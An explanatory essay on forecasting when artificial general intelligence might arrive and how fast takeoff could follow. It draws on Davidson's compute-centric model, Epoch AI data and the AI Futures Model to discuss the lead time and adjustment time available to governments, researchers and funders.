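# Planning for worlds where advanced AI arrives early and then advances fast

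## Arrival date, takeoff speed and the time available to prepare

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments, researchers and charitable funders are trying to prepare for it without knowing when it will come or how abruptly. Forecasters usually treat the arrival date, which they call "timelines", and the speed of "takeoff" as separate questions. Takeoff means either the transition from AI that can do a substantial share of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it, or the transition from there to superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything.

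Arrival date and takeoff speed may depend on each other. If AGI turns out to need little computing power, it may come soon and also move quickly from partial to full automation. People would then have fewer years to prepare and less time to react once the transition begins. Thinking clearly about this kind of early-and-fast world requires distinguishing several quantities that people often confuse.

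### The basic quantities

Much of the vocabulary comes from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that the human brain does or that a person could do remotely. A plumber does cognitive work when figuring out from a ceiling stain which pipe has failed, but replacing the pipe is mostly physical. AGI in this sense could be many narrow AIs working together rather than a single system.

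An arrival date for advanced AI means little unless the forecaster specifies which milestone it refers to. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses several milestones short of AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI for which the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a Superhuman AI Researcher as AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

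Takeoff is a period of time rather than a date. In a supermarket automating its checkouts, it would run from the first useful self-service tills to the day the last cashier leaves.

The remaining quantities concern computing. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, the unit of computing work. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, and so Davidson works with effective compute, which for the largest training run is a product of three factors:

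effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, just as doubling a car's kilometres per litre extends its range as much as doubling its petrol. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may do the work of ten with 2020 software.

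The training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AGI, which nobody has measured. Davidson's median guess was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, more than eleven orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the time, which had used about 3 × 10^24. The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute AI needs to automate all cognitive tasks than to automate 20% of them. Davidson put it at about 10,000, though anything from ten to a hundred million seemed plausible. Davidson made these guesses in 2023, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected.

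Compute overhang is harder to define. The AI Impacts entry *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Others use the term for training AI rather than running it. The LessWrong post *Taboo compute overhang* lists several competing meanings and favors the sense that companies could quickly scale up their largest training runs. A broad definition that covers both uses is existing computing power that companies could quickly use to train or run AI once a method works.

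Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a company that trains AGI could then run many copies on the same hardware. The blog Astral Codex Ten reproduces Davidson's sample calculation, in which a company trains AGI with 10^32 FLOP over four months, using hardware capable of roughly 10^25 FLOP per second. If each copy needs 10^16 FLOP per second, a tenth of that hardware could run 100 million copies to work on software research.

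### Lead time and adjustment time

Planners have two kinds of time. Lead time runs from now to the start of takeoff. Adjustment time is the length of takeoff itself, during which people can still see what is happening and respond. A town on a river, for example, has years to build levees and train crews, and then perhaps a day between the first rise of the water and the crest. The town has to guess where the river will break through when it builds the levees, but it can see where sandbags are needed once the water is rising.

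A long lead time favors work that can't be rushed, such as setting up an agency, negotiating a treaty, training researchers or developing a line of basic research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the examples of outreach to school and university students and support for junior politicians who may later hold senior office. Such efforts would achieve almost nothing if AI research became fully automated in 2027.

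Adjustment time has a different use, because the systems causing the trouble already exist and people can examine them. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that a gradual transition lets people and institutions understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, argues that when a safety method fails during a gradual transition, its designers can change it before the next system is much more powerful.

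A long takeoff might also give safety researchers an extended period in which to use AI workers that are at about human level and reliably controlled. Forethought points out that once AI can do a particular job, an organisation can employ as many equally skilled AI workers at that job as it can pay for, without recruiting. Researchers could also use weaker AI that they trust to monitor stronger AI that they don't. This works less well when capabilities jump between one system and the next.

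For research on how advanced systems fail, a year of adjustment time is probably more useful than a year of lead time, since nobody can run experiments on a system that does not exist. But a ministry can do little with adjustment time if it has no legal power to demand information and no staff who could interpret it, so both have to be in place before that time begins.

### Four combinations

Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* sorts scenarios into a two-by-two matrix by whether AGI arrives early or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. The combinations below follow that matrix, where "early" means within a few years and "late" means a decade or more away.

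If advanced AI arrives early and then advances fast, a government would have to act with the powers and staff it already has, so it can usefully prepare now by writing crisis plans and learning more about what the companies are building. Safety researchers would improve methods that companies can apply immediately. Funders would back existing teams, because new ones could not hire and train people in time.

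If advanced AI arrived early but takeoff was slow, governments would begin poorly prepared but could pass rules in response to real incidents and then revise them. Safety researchers could study each generation of systems and use it to check the next. Funders could keep money in reserve to pay for AI labour as it became good enough.

If advanced AI arrives late and then advances fast, a government could spend the years beforehand building agencies, running drills and developing technology for verifying international agreements, since it would have to act largely from existing plans once the takeoff began. A safety researcher could work on foundational questions and train successors. A funder could let an endowment grow, provided the trustees could release it within weeks.

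If advanced AI arrives late and then advances slowly, a government could watch it spread through the economy for years before writing its main laws. It could also build working relations with China, which Forethought considers as likely as the United States to lead if AI research is not fully automated until 2045. A safety researcher could leave many problems to later colleagues who know more and have AI assistants, and a funder could invest in students, new institutions and a Chinese safety research community.

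The difference between early and late arrival matters most for people who have already chosen a strategy. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to pay off within six to twelve months, and urges them to seek a pause or much slower development instead. That advice makes sense if advanced AI arrives early and then advances fast, but following it would waste much long-term work if AI arrives late. Governments can plan more broadly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND in which the United States would preserve its options by spending money now on visibility into computing, tools for verifying agreements and "break-glass" plans for crises.

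Altman thinks the safest combination is early arrival with slow takeoff, partly because early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang. If so, early arrival would tend to slow takeoff, which is the opposite of the link that worries people planning for early-and-fast worlds. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay objected that if AGI came very soon, companies could still increase their computing a lot, which looks like a large overhang. The disagreement is partly over the word "overhang", since Altman seems to mean the chips that would pile up during a delay, while the commenter seems to mean the chips that companies could already turn to AI.

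### Where takeoff starts and ends

No natural event marks the start of takeoff, so Davidson dates it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He calls the figure "fairly arbitrary". A single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do it within a year if they made it a priority. World output in 2020 was about $100 trillion, and half of it paid for human labour, so the 20% mark corresponds to roughly $10 trillion of extra output a year.

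Others measure takeoff between different milestones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project measures from the Automated Coder to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, starts takeoff later, at the Superhuman AI Researcher. METR therefore counts the months or years between automated coding and automated research as time before arrival, while the AI Futures Project counts them as part of takeoff.

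Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, looks outside the computer altogether. Suppose AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. The estimates that follow from these choices are hard to compare:

| Source | Start | End | Estimate |
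|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 20% of tasks in the general economy | 100% of those tasks | Median 2.9 years in simulation |
| Davidson | 20% of tasks in AI software and hardware research | 100% of those tasks | Median 4.3 years in the same simulation |
| Davidson | AGI | Superintelligence | Less than a year, as a best guess |
| AI Futures Project (Eli Lifland's forecast, December 2025) | Automated Coder | ASI | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |
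| Cotra | Automation of scientists' intellectual work | Physical technology far beyond today's | Months on a fast view, years on a slow one |

Davidson's two medians come from the same simulated futures. Takeoff in AI research looks slower mainly because it may start sooner. If AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, AI passes the 20% mark in research well before it does elsewhere.

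The milestones also determine how much lead time a forecast leaves. Davidson puts AGI at the end of takeoff, so the years until AGI are lead time plus adjustment time. Suppose AGI comes at the end of 2035, nine years from now. A three-year takeoff leaves six years of lead time, and a six-year takeoff leaves three. Bostrom's definition starts takeoff at human-level AI, so all nine years count as lead time. People who agree on the date of AGI can still disagree about much of what follows. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but expect a very long wait before AI transforms the physical world.

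The time available to adjust may also run out before takeoff ends. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes among the things a timeline can measure a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Planners can use only the time before that point, even if AI keeps improving for years afterward.

Speed is also distinct from continuity. A takeoff is continuous if AI improves without large jumps in ability, however quickly it improves. Astral Codex Ten compares Davidson's forecast with the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still very steep. Suppose AI developers cross a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute at a steady rate over three years. Effective compute then doubles about every twelve weeks, without any jump. If a legislature took eighteen months to pass a bill during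 that period, the law would apply to systems trained with 100 times the effective compute of those that existed when work on the bill began.

### The planning question

How much effort a scenario should get depends on its probability and on its leverage, which is Forethought's term for the impact one can expect from a strategy if that scenario comes true. Dividing effort by probability alone, so that a scenario with a 20% chance gets a fifth of the work, is simpler but works poorly when the same effort would achieve more in one scenario than in another. If short lead times tend to come with short adjustment times, should early-arrival worlds get more effort than their probability alone suggests, and what kind of effort?

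Some people think more effort should go into preparing for worlds where advanced AI arrives early and then advances fast, because such worlds are dangerous and few others are preparing for them. Others think at least some kinds of effort should focus on worlds where it arrives later, because resources and understanding grow with time. Forethought suggests that researchers who can start work immediately may do the most good by preparing for early arrival, while funders may do more by preparing for the mid-2030s.

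The kind of effort matters as much as the amount. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) separates problems that people can leave until advanced AI can help from those where the opportunity to act closes early. In a short takeoff, more of the work falls into the second group because there is less time to use that help.

The time available to prepare may now be about a year. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Mowshowitz put the chance somewhat below half and argued that, given the uncertainty, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case the decisive events come later.

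## Why low compute requirements would bring both early arrival and fast takeoff

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy makes the most detailed case that if AGI arrived early, takeoff would also be fast. The argument depends on one unknown, the amount of compute needed to train AGI. If that requirement is low, companies need fewer years of growth in chips, spending and algorithms to reach AGI. Takeoff is also shorter, because the effective FLOP gap can't be very wide and companies have more room to speed up while they cross it.

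AGI in 2028 would suggest a compute requirement some five orders of magnitude below Davidson's median of 10^36 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This figure assumes that growth lasts until 2028 and that algorithms double in efficiency every year from 2020, which would bring the largest run to roughly 10^31 FLOP in terms of 2020 algorithms.

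### A limit on the gap

As long as existing AI cannot readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, the compute gap between AI that can and AGI must be smaller than the gap between existing AI and AGI. In 2023 Davidson judged that even a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about 300 times the largest at the time, would not reach the 20% mark. By that estimate, the gap between the 20% mark and AGI is less than nine orders of magnitude if AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, less than four if it needs 10^31, and less than two if it needs 10^29.

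This is only an upper limit, so a low requirement rules out a wide gap but a high one doesn't guarantee it. Davidson had another reason to expect high requirements and wide gaps to go together, because some abilities may need "long-horizon" training, in which a model has to think for the equivalent of months, rather than seconds, to get a single example to learn from. A month is about five orders of magnitude longer than ten seconds. If short-horizon training is enough for a fifth of the world's cognitive work but the rest needs long-horizon training, AGI takes a lot of compute and the gap is wide.

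There is little direct evidence about the width of the gap. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude of compute, might take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. Comparing brain sizes gives a smaller figure. A human brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points, so extrapolating far beyond the data, one ten times larger would add about 120. That looks like enough to cross the gap, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, or two orders of magnitude. But this comparison treats ability as a single scale, while AI is often far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so limited systems can take over a good deal of work early.

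Someone who is confident that the gap is wide can infer that the compute requirement is high. AI took decades to pass through the human range in chess, Go and draughts, and if it takes anywhere near as long across the whole economy, the gap is wide. Davidson includes this in his strongest case for a slow takeoff. The limit on the gap shows that a low requirement and a wide gap can't both be true, but not which of them to reject.

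Early arrival and fast takeoff are linked partly by arithmetic. Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI can readily automate 20% of tasks until AGI. If AI hasn't reached that 20% threshold yet and AGI arrives at the end of 2028, takeoff can last about two years at most. This doesn't limit the time from AGI to superintelligence.

### Room to speed up

A company can enlarge its biggest training run by waiting for the world to make more and better chips, or by using a larger share of the chips that exist. Using a larger share is quicker, but the share can only grow so far. If AGI is easy to train, the biggest run still uses a tiny share when takeoff begins at the 20% mark, so companies can make most of this one-off increase during takeoff. If AGI is hard to train, they have already made much of the increase by the time they reach that mark.

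In 2023 Davidson thought the share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude, and that this room would shrink to one or two by 2030. He then estimated how fast effective compute would grow once companies and governments had "woken up" to AI's value, leaving aside any help from AI itself:

| What grows | Rate | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing in the largest run | Rises until it reaches a limit | About 0.3 |
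| World spending on AI computing | Doubles about every 3 years | About 0.1 |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles about every 3 years, later faster | 0.1 at first |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles about every 2.2 years | About 0.14 |

Davidson put the combined rate at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising, and about 0.4 afterwards. If the share has one order of magnitude left to grow, a company facing a gap of four orders of magnitude has to cover the other three at 0.4 a year, which takes 7.5 years (3 ÷ 0.4). With a gap of two, growth in the share can cover up to half, and the company closes the gap in two to three years, so halving the gap cuts the time by more than half.

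AI's contribution to research would shorten both. In a very simple model from Davidson, research moves at a speed of 1/x, where x is the fraction of the gap still to cross. Speed doubles by the halfway point and keeps rising. Crossing the last 80% then takes 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32 units of time, against 0.8 units at constant speed. AI's help therefore makes takeoff 2.5 times as fast, the same factor he found in his full simulation. If it applied equally to both cases, eight years would become about three, and two to three years would become about one.

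### How much of the room companies have used

Those inputs date from 2023, and companies have spent heavily since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting all its uses. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half. A company with 12% could grow its computing power about eightfold, a little under one order of magnitude, before it had every AI chip in the world.

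A single training run uses far fewer chips than a company has. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, and in 2025 the company split it roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development. In 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company could therefore make one run perhaps another ten times larger by diverting chips from customers and experiments, though it would lose revenue and much of what it learns about how to train the next model. Both kinds of room together come to at most roughly two orders of magnitude. Davidson's three to four orders of magnitude have shrunk about as fast as he expected, or somewhat faster.

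World supply, however, has grown much faster than he assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. That is almost 0.5 orders of magnitude in a year, compared with about 0.2 implied by the spending and hardware rows of the table. OpenAI quadrupled its own computing, so its share of the total rose by only a third.

Fourfold growth in computing, plus Davidson's original rate for algorithms, now gives about 0.74 orders of magnitude a year. A gap of four orders of magnitude then takes about five and a half years to cross, and a gap of two takes half as long. The company crosses both gaps at the same speed because it has room to keep growing in either case. At those rates, only the limit on the gap still connects a low requirement with a fast takeoff, and the argument about the share of chips no longer does.

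But growth of that kind probably can't last through a long takeoff. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading laboratories start with 20% of the world's AI computing between them, keep growing a third faster than the world total, and have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production, and to keep up fourfold growth the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. A company with a wide gap to cross would therefore hit the slowdown partway through, while one with a narrow gap might not. This restores a good part of Davidson's argument, unless AI has sped up the economy enough by then to pay for the chips.

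*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some idea of the size of the effect. It forecasts when AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a month. The date moves from 2029 to 2033 once the forecast includes the slower growth in OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which run to 2030. The calculation is mainly illustrative, and it assumes that better software alone does not set off runaway progress in AI research. If that assumption holds, a high compute requirement delays AGI both because companies need more compute and because their compute grows more slowly as they approach the requirement.

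### Other reasons for an early arrival

AGI could also come earlier than expected even if the requirement is as high as Davidson supposed. If the requirement stays at 10^36 FLOP but the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to six, the 20% mark falls at 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^32, so companies reach it sooner. From then on AI helps with research and attracts investment, which brings AGI forward. But takeoff is slower, because the two milestones are further apart.

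A later arrival date generally suggests a slower takeoff, but by the same reasoning, a very late date may suggest a faster one. Davidson thought that a world without AGI in 2060 would probably need both a high compute requirement and a narrow gap. In that world, AI would give researchers little help until it was nearly able to replace them, and then the last stretch would go quickly.

A sudden improvement in algorithms could also bring AGI early. A big enough one might carry AI across even a wide gap in one step, while most of the world's chips were still free to run the resulting system. Davidson estimated about a 6% chance that AI would jump ahead, somewhere around the human range, by more than ten years of progress at earlier rates.

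If companies buy chips sooner than expected, AGI comes sooner, but they have less room left to expand when it does. This was part of Altman's case in 2023 for preferring early arrival with slow takeoff. Hadshar and Lintz, who did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the case, set it out at greater length the same year. They conceded that late arrival with an equally slow takeoff would be better, if anybody could choose it, but argued that takeoff is more likely to be slow if AI comes early. Overhang might be smaller now than later, because new computing technology, a rush of capital or the end of a ban on large training runs could each suddenly make much more computing available. Companies might also find it easier to coordinate while the few at the frontier were all Western and mostly willing to talk about the risks.

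The point about coordination is weaker now than when it was made, because by May 2026 Epoch AI was describing open models such as China's DeepSeek as not too far behind in quality. The case also holds only if a year during takeoff is worth much more than a year before it. Suppose heavier spending brings AGI forward by two years and makes takeoff one year longer. Since takeoff ends at AGI, it starts three years sooner, so people lose three years to prepare before takeoff and gain one year to adjust during it. That trade would suit safety researchers better than a government that still has to recruit staff and pass laws.

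Overhang is also large while companies can still increase their spending, an objection raised earlier to Altman's essay. A company that trained AGI on a tenth of the world's chips could try to buy or rent the rest, whereas a company that already used most of them would have to wait for factories to make more. Companies' spending also increases the supply of chips by paying for new factories and data centres. At the end of 2025, after OpenAI's computing had grown 17-fold in two years, others still held most AI chips. Altman later sought money to expand chip manufacturing, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to keep overhang small.

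Altman's argument works better as a warning about stopping and starting again. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this formally for the period between the Automated Coder and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, that period lasts 18 months at full speed. It also assumes that installed computing power keeps growing whatever a laboratory does, so a laboratory that pauses has more of it at each later level of capability. At the 2025 growth rate, there would be about three times as many chips after a year's pause. The assumption is reasonable if one laboratory stops while its rivals continue. It is much less safe for a general halt, because the companies that stopped would include those whose demand drives growth in chip production, and a policy to slow AI could also restrict chips.

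### Could a late takeoff be the faster one?

In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was not sure early arrival means faster takeoff, and that part of him suspected the reverse. If AI comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated, and the first methods to succeed will probably use it inefficiently. That would leave easy efficiency gains for the new AI researchers to find. Suppose the first system that can do research fills a data centre. An algorithm that let it run on a tenth of the chips would let the same data centre run ten times as many AI researchers.

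In his own group's model, by contrast, shorter timelines tend to go with faster takeoff. The group attributes this partly to parameters that increase the effect of automation both before and after AI takes over coding. It also specified in advance that coding ability and research judgement tend to improve quickly or slowly together. So the model has a second shared unknown, how much automation helps research, and the forecasters built in some of the correlation by assumption.

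One of Davidson's caveats gives Kokotajlo some support. If AGI takes less than about 10^28 FLOP to train, companies may not be able to run enough copies to speed up research much. In Davidson's sample calculation, the number of copies is proportional to the training requirement, provided each copy still takes 10^16 FLOP per second to run. There is enough hardware for about 10 trillion copies if the requirement is 10^36 FLOP, but only about 100,000 if it is 10^28. Using a tenth of that smaller amount of hardware for software research would give a company 10,000 AI researchers, compared with the tens of thousands of people Davidson estimated were already doing such work.

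The caveat is probably weaker now than in 2023, because companies keep large fleets of chips for customers and experiments and could use them for research instead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. At roughly 10^15 FLOP per second each, those chips could run about 170,000 copies, not counting improvements in algorithms since 2020. An AGI that is easy to train may also be a smaller system that needs little compute to run. Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of AGI even with such obstacles.

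Kokotajlo and Davidson may each be right about a different part of takeoff. Up to AGI, the speed depends mostly on the width of the gap and the room to expand, so a low compute requirement makes takeoff faster. From AGI to superintelligence, it depends more on how many copies of the AGI can do the research, and a high requirement means there are more copies. If AGI requires little compute, people might therefore have little time before it arrives but slightly more afterwards than they feared.

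Abundant computing might even shorten the first part when AGI is hard to train, because AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger. Davidson thought that companies with enough chips to run trillions of copies might reach full automation with a training run one to three orders of magnitude smaller than AGI would otherwise need, which would make a wide gap much narrower.

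### A sign of fast takeoff or a cause of it

Davidson argues that early arrival is a sign of fast takeoff because both follow from a low compute requirement, though neither causes the other. Similarly, candidates who finish an exam early have often found it easy, and they probably got through the second half quickly. Starting the exam an hour late would make everyone finish later without making it harder, just as delaying advanced AI would not by itself raise the compute requirement.

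An early start would give a planner reason to expect a shorter takeoff, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the training requirement is equally likely to be low, so that takeoff lasts one year, or high, so that it lasts eight. The chance that takeoff starts by 2030 is 80% if the requirement is low and 10% if it is high. If takeoff does start by 2030, the chance that the requirement is low rises from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, and the expected length is just under two years. If takeoff hasn't started by then, the chance that the requirement is low falls to 18%, and the expected length rises to almost seven years.

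Now suppose that governments ban large training runs, so takeoff can't start before 2031 whatever the compute requirement is. If 2030 then passes without takeoff, nobody has learned anything about the requirement. The chance that it is low is still 50%, and the expected length of takeoff is still four and a half years. A ministry that became less concerned because it expects later AI to advance more slowly would be treating the effect of its own ban as evidence about the technology.

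The ban might still be worth having for the extra lead time. It might also change the speed of takeoff, but only through other things it alters, such as the supply of chips. If chips pile up in the meantime, takeoff could be faster. If the ban holds back chip production, or safety researchers use the time well enough that companies can move carefully, people could have longer to react. Similarly, companies that hurry don't lower the amount of compute that training requires, so the correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff is no evidence that they are making takeoff faster. Altman's hope that they are making it slower depends on what happens to the supply of chips.

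Planners need to know why AI is coming early, as well as when, to judge how much time there will be to adjust. Two worlds could both reach AGI in 2030. In the first, AI did little of the world's work until 2029, and the leading company reached AGI with a twentieth of the world's chips. In the second, AI could already do a fifth of cognitive work in 2026, and the leading companies had to take over most of the world's computing to automate the rest. A government in the second world would have had four years to watch the transition and respond. A government in the first would have had about one year, and most of the world's chips would still be available for further AI development.

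## How strong the link is in simulation models

A low compute requirement would tend to bring AGI early and make takeoff fast. Forecasters have tried to estimate how much faster with Monte Carlo simulations. The forecaster gives each uncertain input, such as the training requirement, a range of possible values. A computer draws a value from every range, runs the model once, and records when AGI arrives and how long takeoff lasts. After thousands of draws, the forecaster counts the outcomes. If takeoff lasts less than a year in 1,500 of 10,000 runs, the estimated chance of such a fast takeoff is 15%. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the ranges and equations used.

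### Davidson's two simulations

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy used a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. At each step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and the share of tasks AI can do with that much, then uses that share to set how fast algorithms and chips improve and spending grows in the next step. Once AI can do half the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. Even with unlimited AI workers on the automated half, the remaining human tasks limit the increase to about eightfold. More generally, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and, on Davidson's best guess about such bottlenecks, at most 1/(1 − x)³.

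Takeoff lasts about five years when every input is set to Davidson's best guess, but the median over 10,000 random draws is about three years. Roughly one year of the difference comes from the upper limit on the effective FLOP gap. A draw with a low training requirement can't also have a wide gap, so the median gap falls from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The other year comes from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

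Davidson ran the simulation first with a median training requirement of about 10^36 FLOP and then, because some people thought that far too high, with a median of about 10^31. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website that lets visitors change the inputs, presents both versions and describes them as identical apart from the distribution of training requirements. In the table, a tenth of the simulated results fall below the value in the 10% row, so that row shows the earliest arrivals and the fastest takeoffs.

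| Percentile | Full automation, 10^36 | Full automation, 10^31 | Takeoff in the general economy, 10^36 | Takeoff in the general economy, 10^31 | Takeoff in AI research, 10^36 | Takeoff in AI research, 10^31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2030 | 2027 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 20% | 2033 | 2029 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2034 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
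| 80% | 2070 | 2044 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2055 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 9.1 |

The differences between the two runs are more useful than the dates, which are now mostly of historical interest. According to the AI Futures Project, the Full Takeoff Model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for the faster growth in computing and algorithms since 2023.

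Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude brings median full automation forward by almost ten years and shortens the median takeoff in the general economy by about 14 months. Median lead time before takeoff, measured from 2023, falls from roughly 17 years to 9, though this is approximate because medians don't subtract exactly. Lead time and takeoff both shrink by a little under half, but most of the years lost come before takeoff. Takeoff changes most at the slow end. The chance that it lasts more than six years drops from about a quarter to a tenth, while takeoffs that were already fast become only a few months faster.

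The takeoff figures exclude every future in which full automation hasn't happened by 2100. This removes at least a tenth of the futures in the first run and a smaller share in the second, so the two sets aren't perfectly comparable.

The link is much weaker for research and development in AI software and hardware. The median takeoff shortens by only seven months, and the fastest tenth gets no faster. This may be because a world with a low requirement has fewer chips when research becomes automated, and so fewer AI researchers to speed up progress.

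Takeoff in AI research is about 1.4 years longer than in the general economy in the first run, and 2 years longer in the second. Since research should also reach full automation no later than the rest of the economy, its takeoff probably starts at least that much sooner. If AGI is easy to train, a government that can see inside AI companies therefore has a larger advantage in warning time over one that waits for economic statistics, when other kinds of warning are getting shorter.

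### What the forecaster puts in by hand

Some of the link in these results comes from Davidson's choice to correlate certain inputs. He set a medium correlation between the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap, since a need for long-horizon training would raise both. He set another between low requirements and fast growth in investment, since spending is easier to multiply from a small base. Both correlations make AI advance faster in futures where it arrives early. Davidson thinks he probably set them too high, which would exaggerate the extremes, but he also kept every input except the training requirement within a fixed range, which reduces the extremes.

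Other parts of the link come from observation. Davidson rejected draws that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, and redrew every input except the training requirement. This is how the simulation limits the gap. The rule was reasonable in 2023, but the 5% threshold would not work today, because METR has since guessed that by January 2026 AI could already do between 25% and 50% of AI research and development. A new run would need to start from that estimate. Rerunning it without the hand-set correlations would show how much of the link remains.

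The two runs also show only what happens when someone lowers the estimated training requirement and changes nothing else. A planner who sees AGI coming early may not know whether the cause is a low requirement, a wide gap or heavy spending. The requirement and the gap are the two inputs that most affect takeoff speed in Davidson's analysis, and their effects oppose each other here. For a given requirement, a wider gap brings AGI sooner but makes takeoff slower, so some of the early futures within either run are slow ones. Sorting the futures by arrival date would probably show a weaker link than changing the requirement alone.

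### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project did sort its simulated futures by date. Its AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. The December version estimated when this would happen by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

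How fast AI advances in the third stage depends largely on a number the group calls b. If AI makes software research go twice as fast, then four times, then eight, each step is a doubling, and b is the time one doubling takes divided by the time the previous one took. When b is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. To keep the analysis simple, the group calculates b as if only research taste were improving, with no extra computing power or better coding.

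If the first doubling takes ten weeks and b is 0.7, the next takes seven weeks and the one after that about five. Five doublings, which make research 32 times as fast, take 28 weeks altogether. If b is 1.2, the same five doublings take 74 weeks.

Three things determine b in the model: how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than the median researcher, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The group's earlier model summed up the balance in a single number, r, with

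b = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder, and b is below 1. The earlier model, which accompanied the group's April 2025 scenario of a rapid transition to superintelligence, *AI 2027*, had a b of about 0.7 at its median settings. In the December model, the median b is 1.2, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. The doublings get faster in 38% of that model's runs, and in 17% of all its runs they speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model.

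The group then picked out the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. A superhuman coder is AI that would match a company's entire programming staff if each programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. Among those runs, 35% have a b below the *AI 2027* value, about twice the share among all runs.

With early arrival, the odds of sharp acceleration rise from about 1:5 to a little better than 1:2, a factor of about 2.6. A planner who accepted the model's link but initially thought sharp acceleration 40% likely would move to about 64% on learning that a superhuman coder was coming in 2027. That is a substantial change, but even in runs with early arrival, sharp acceleration happens only about a third of the time.

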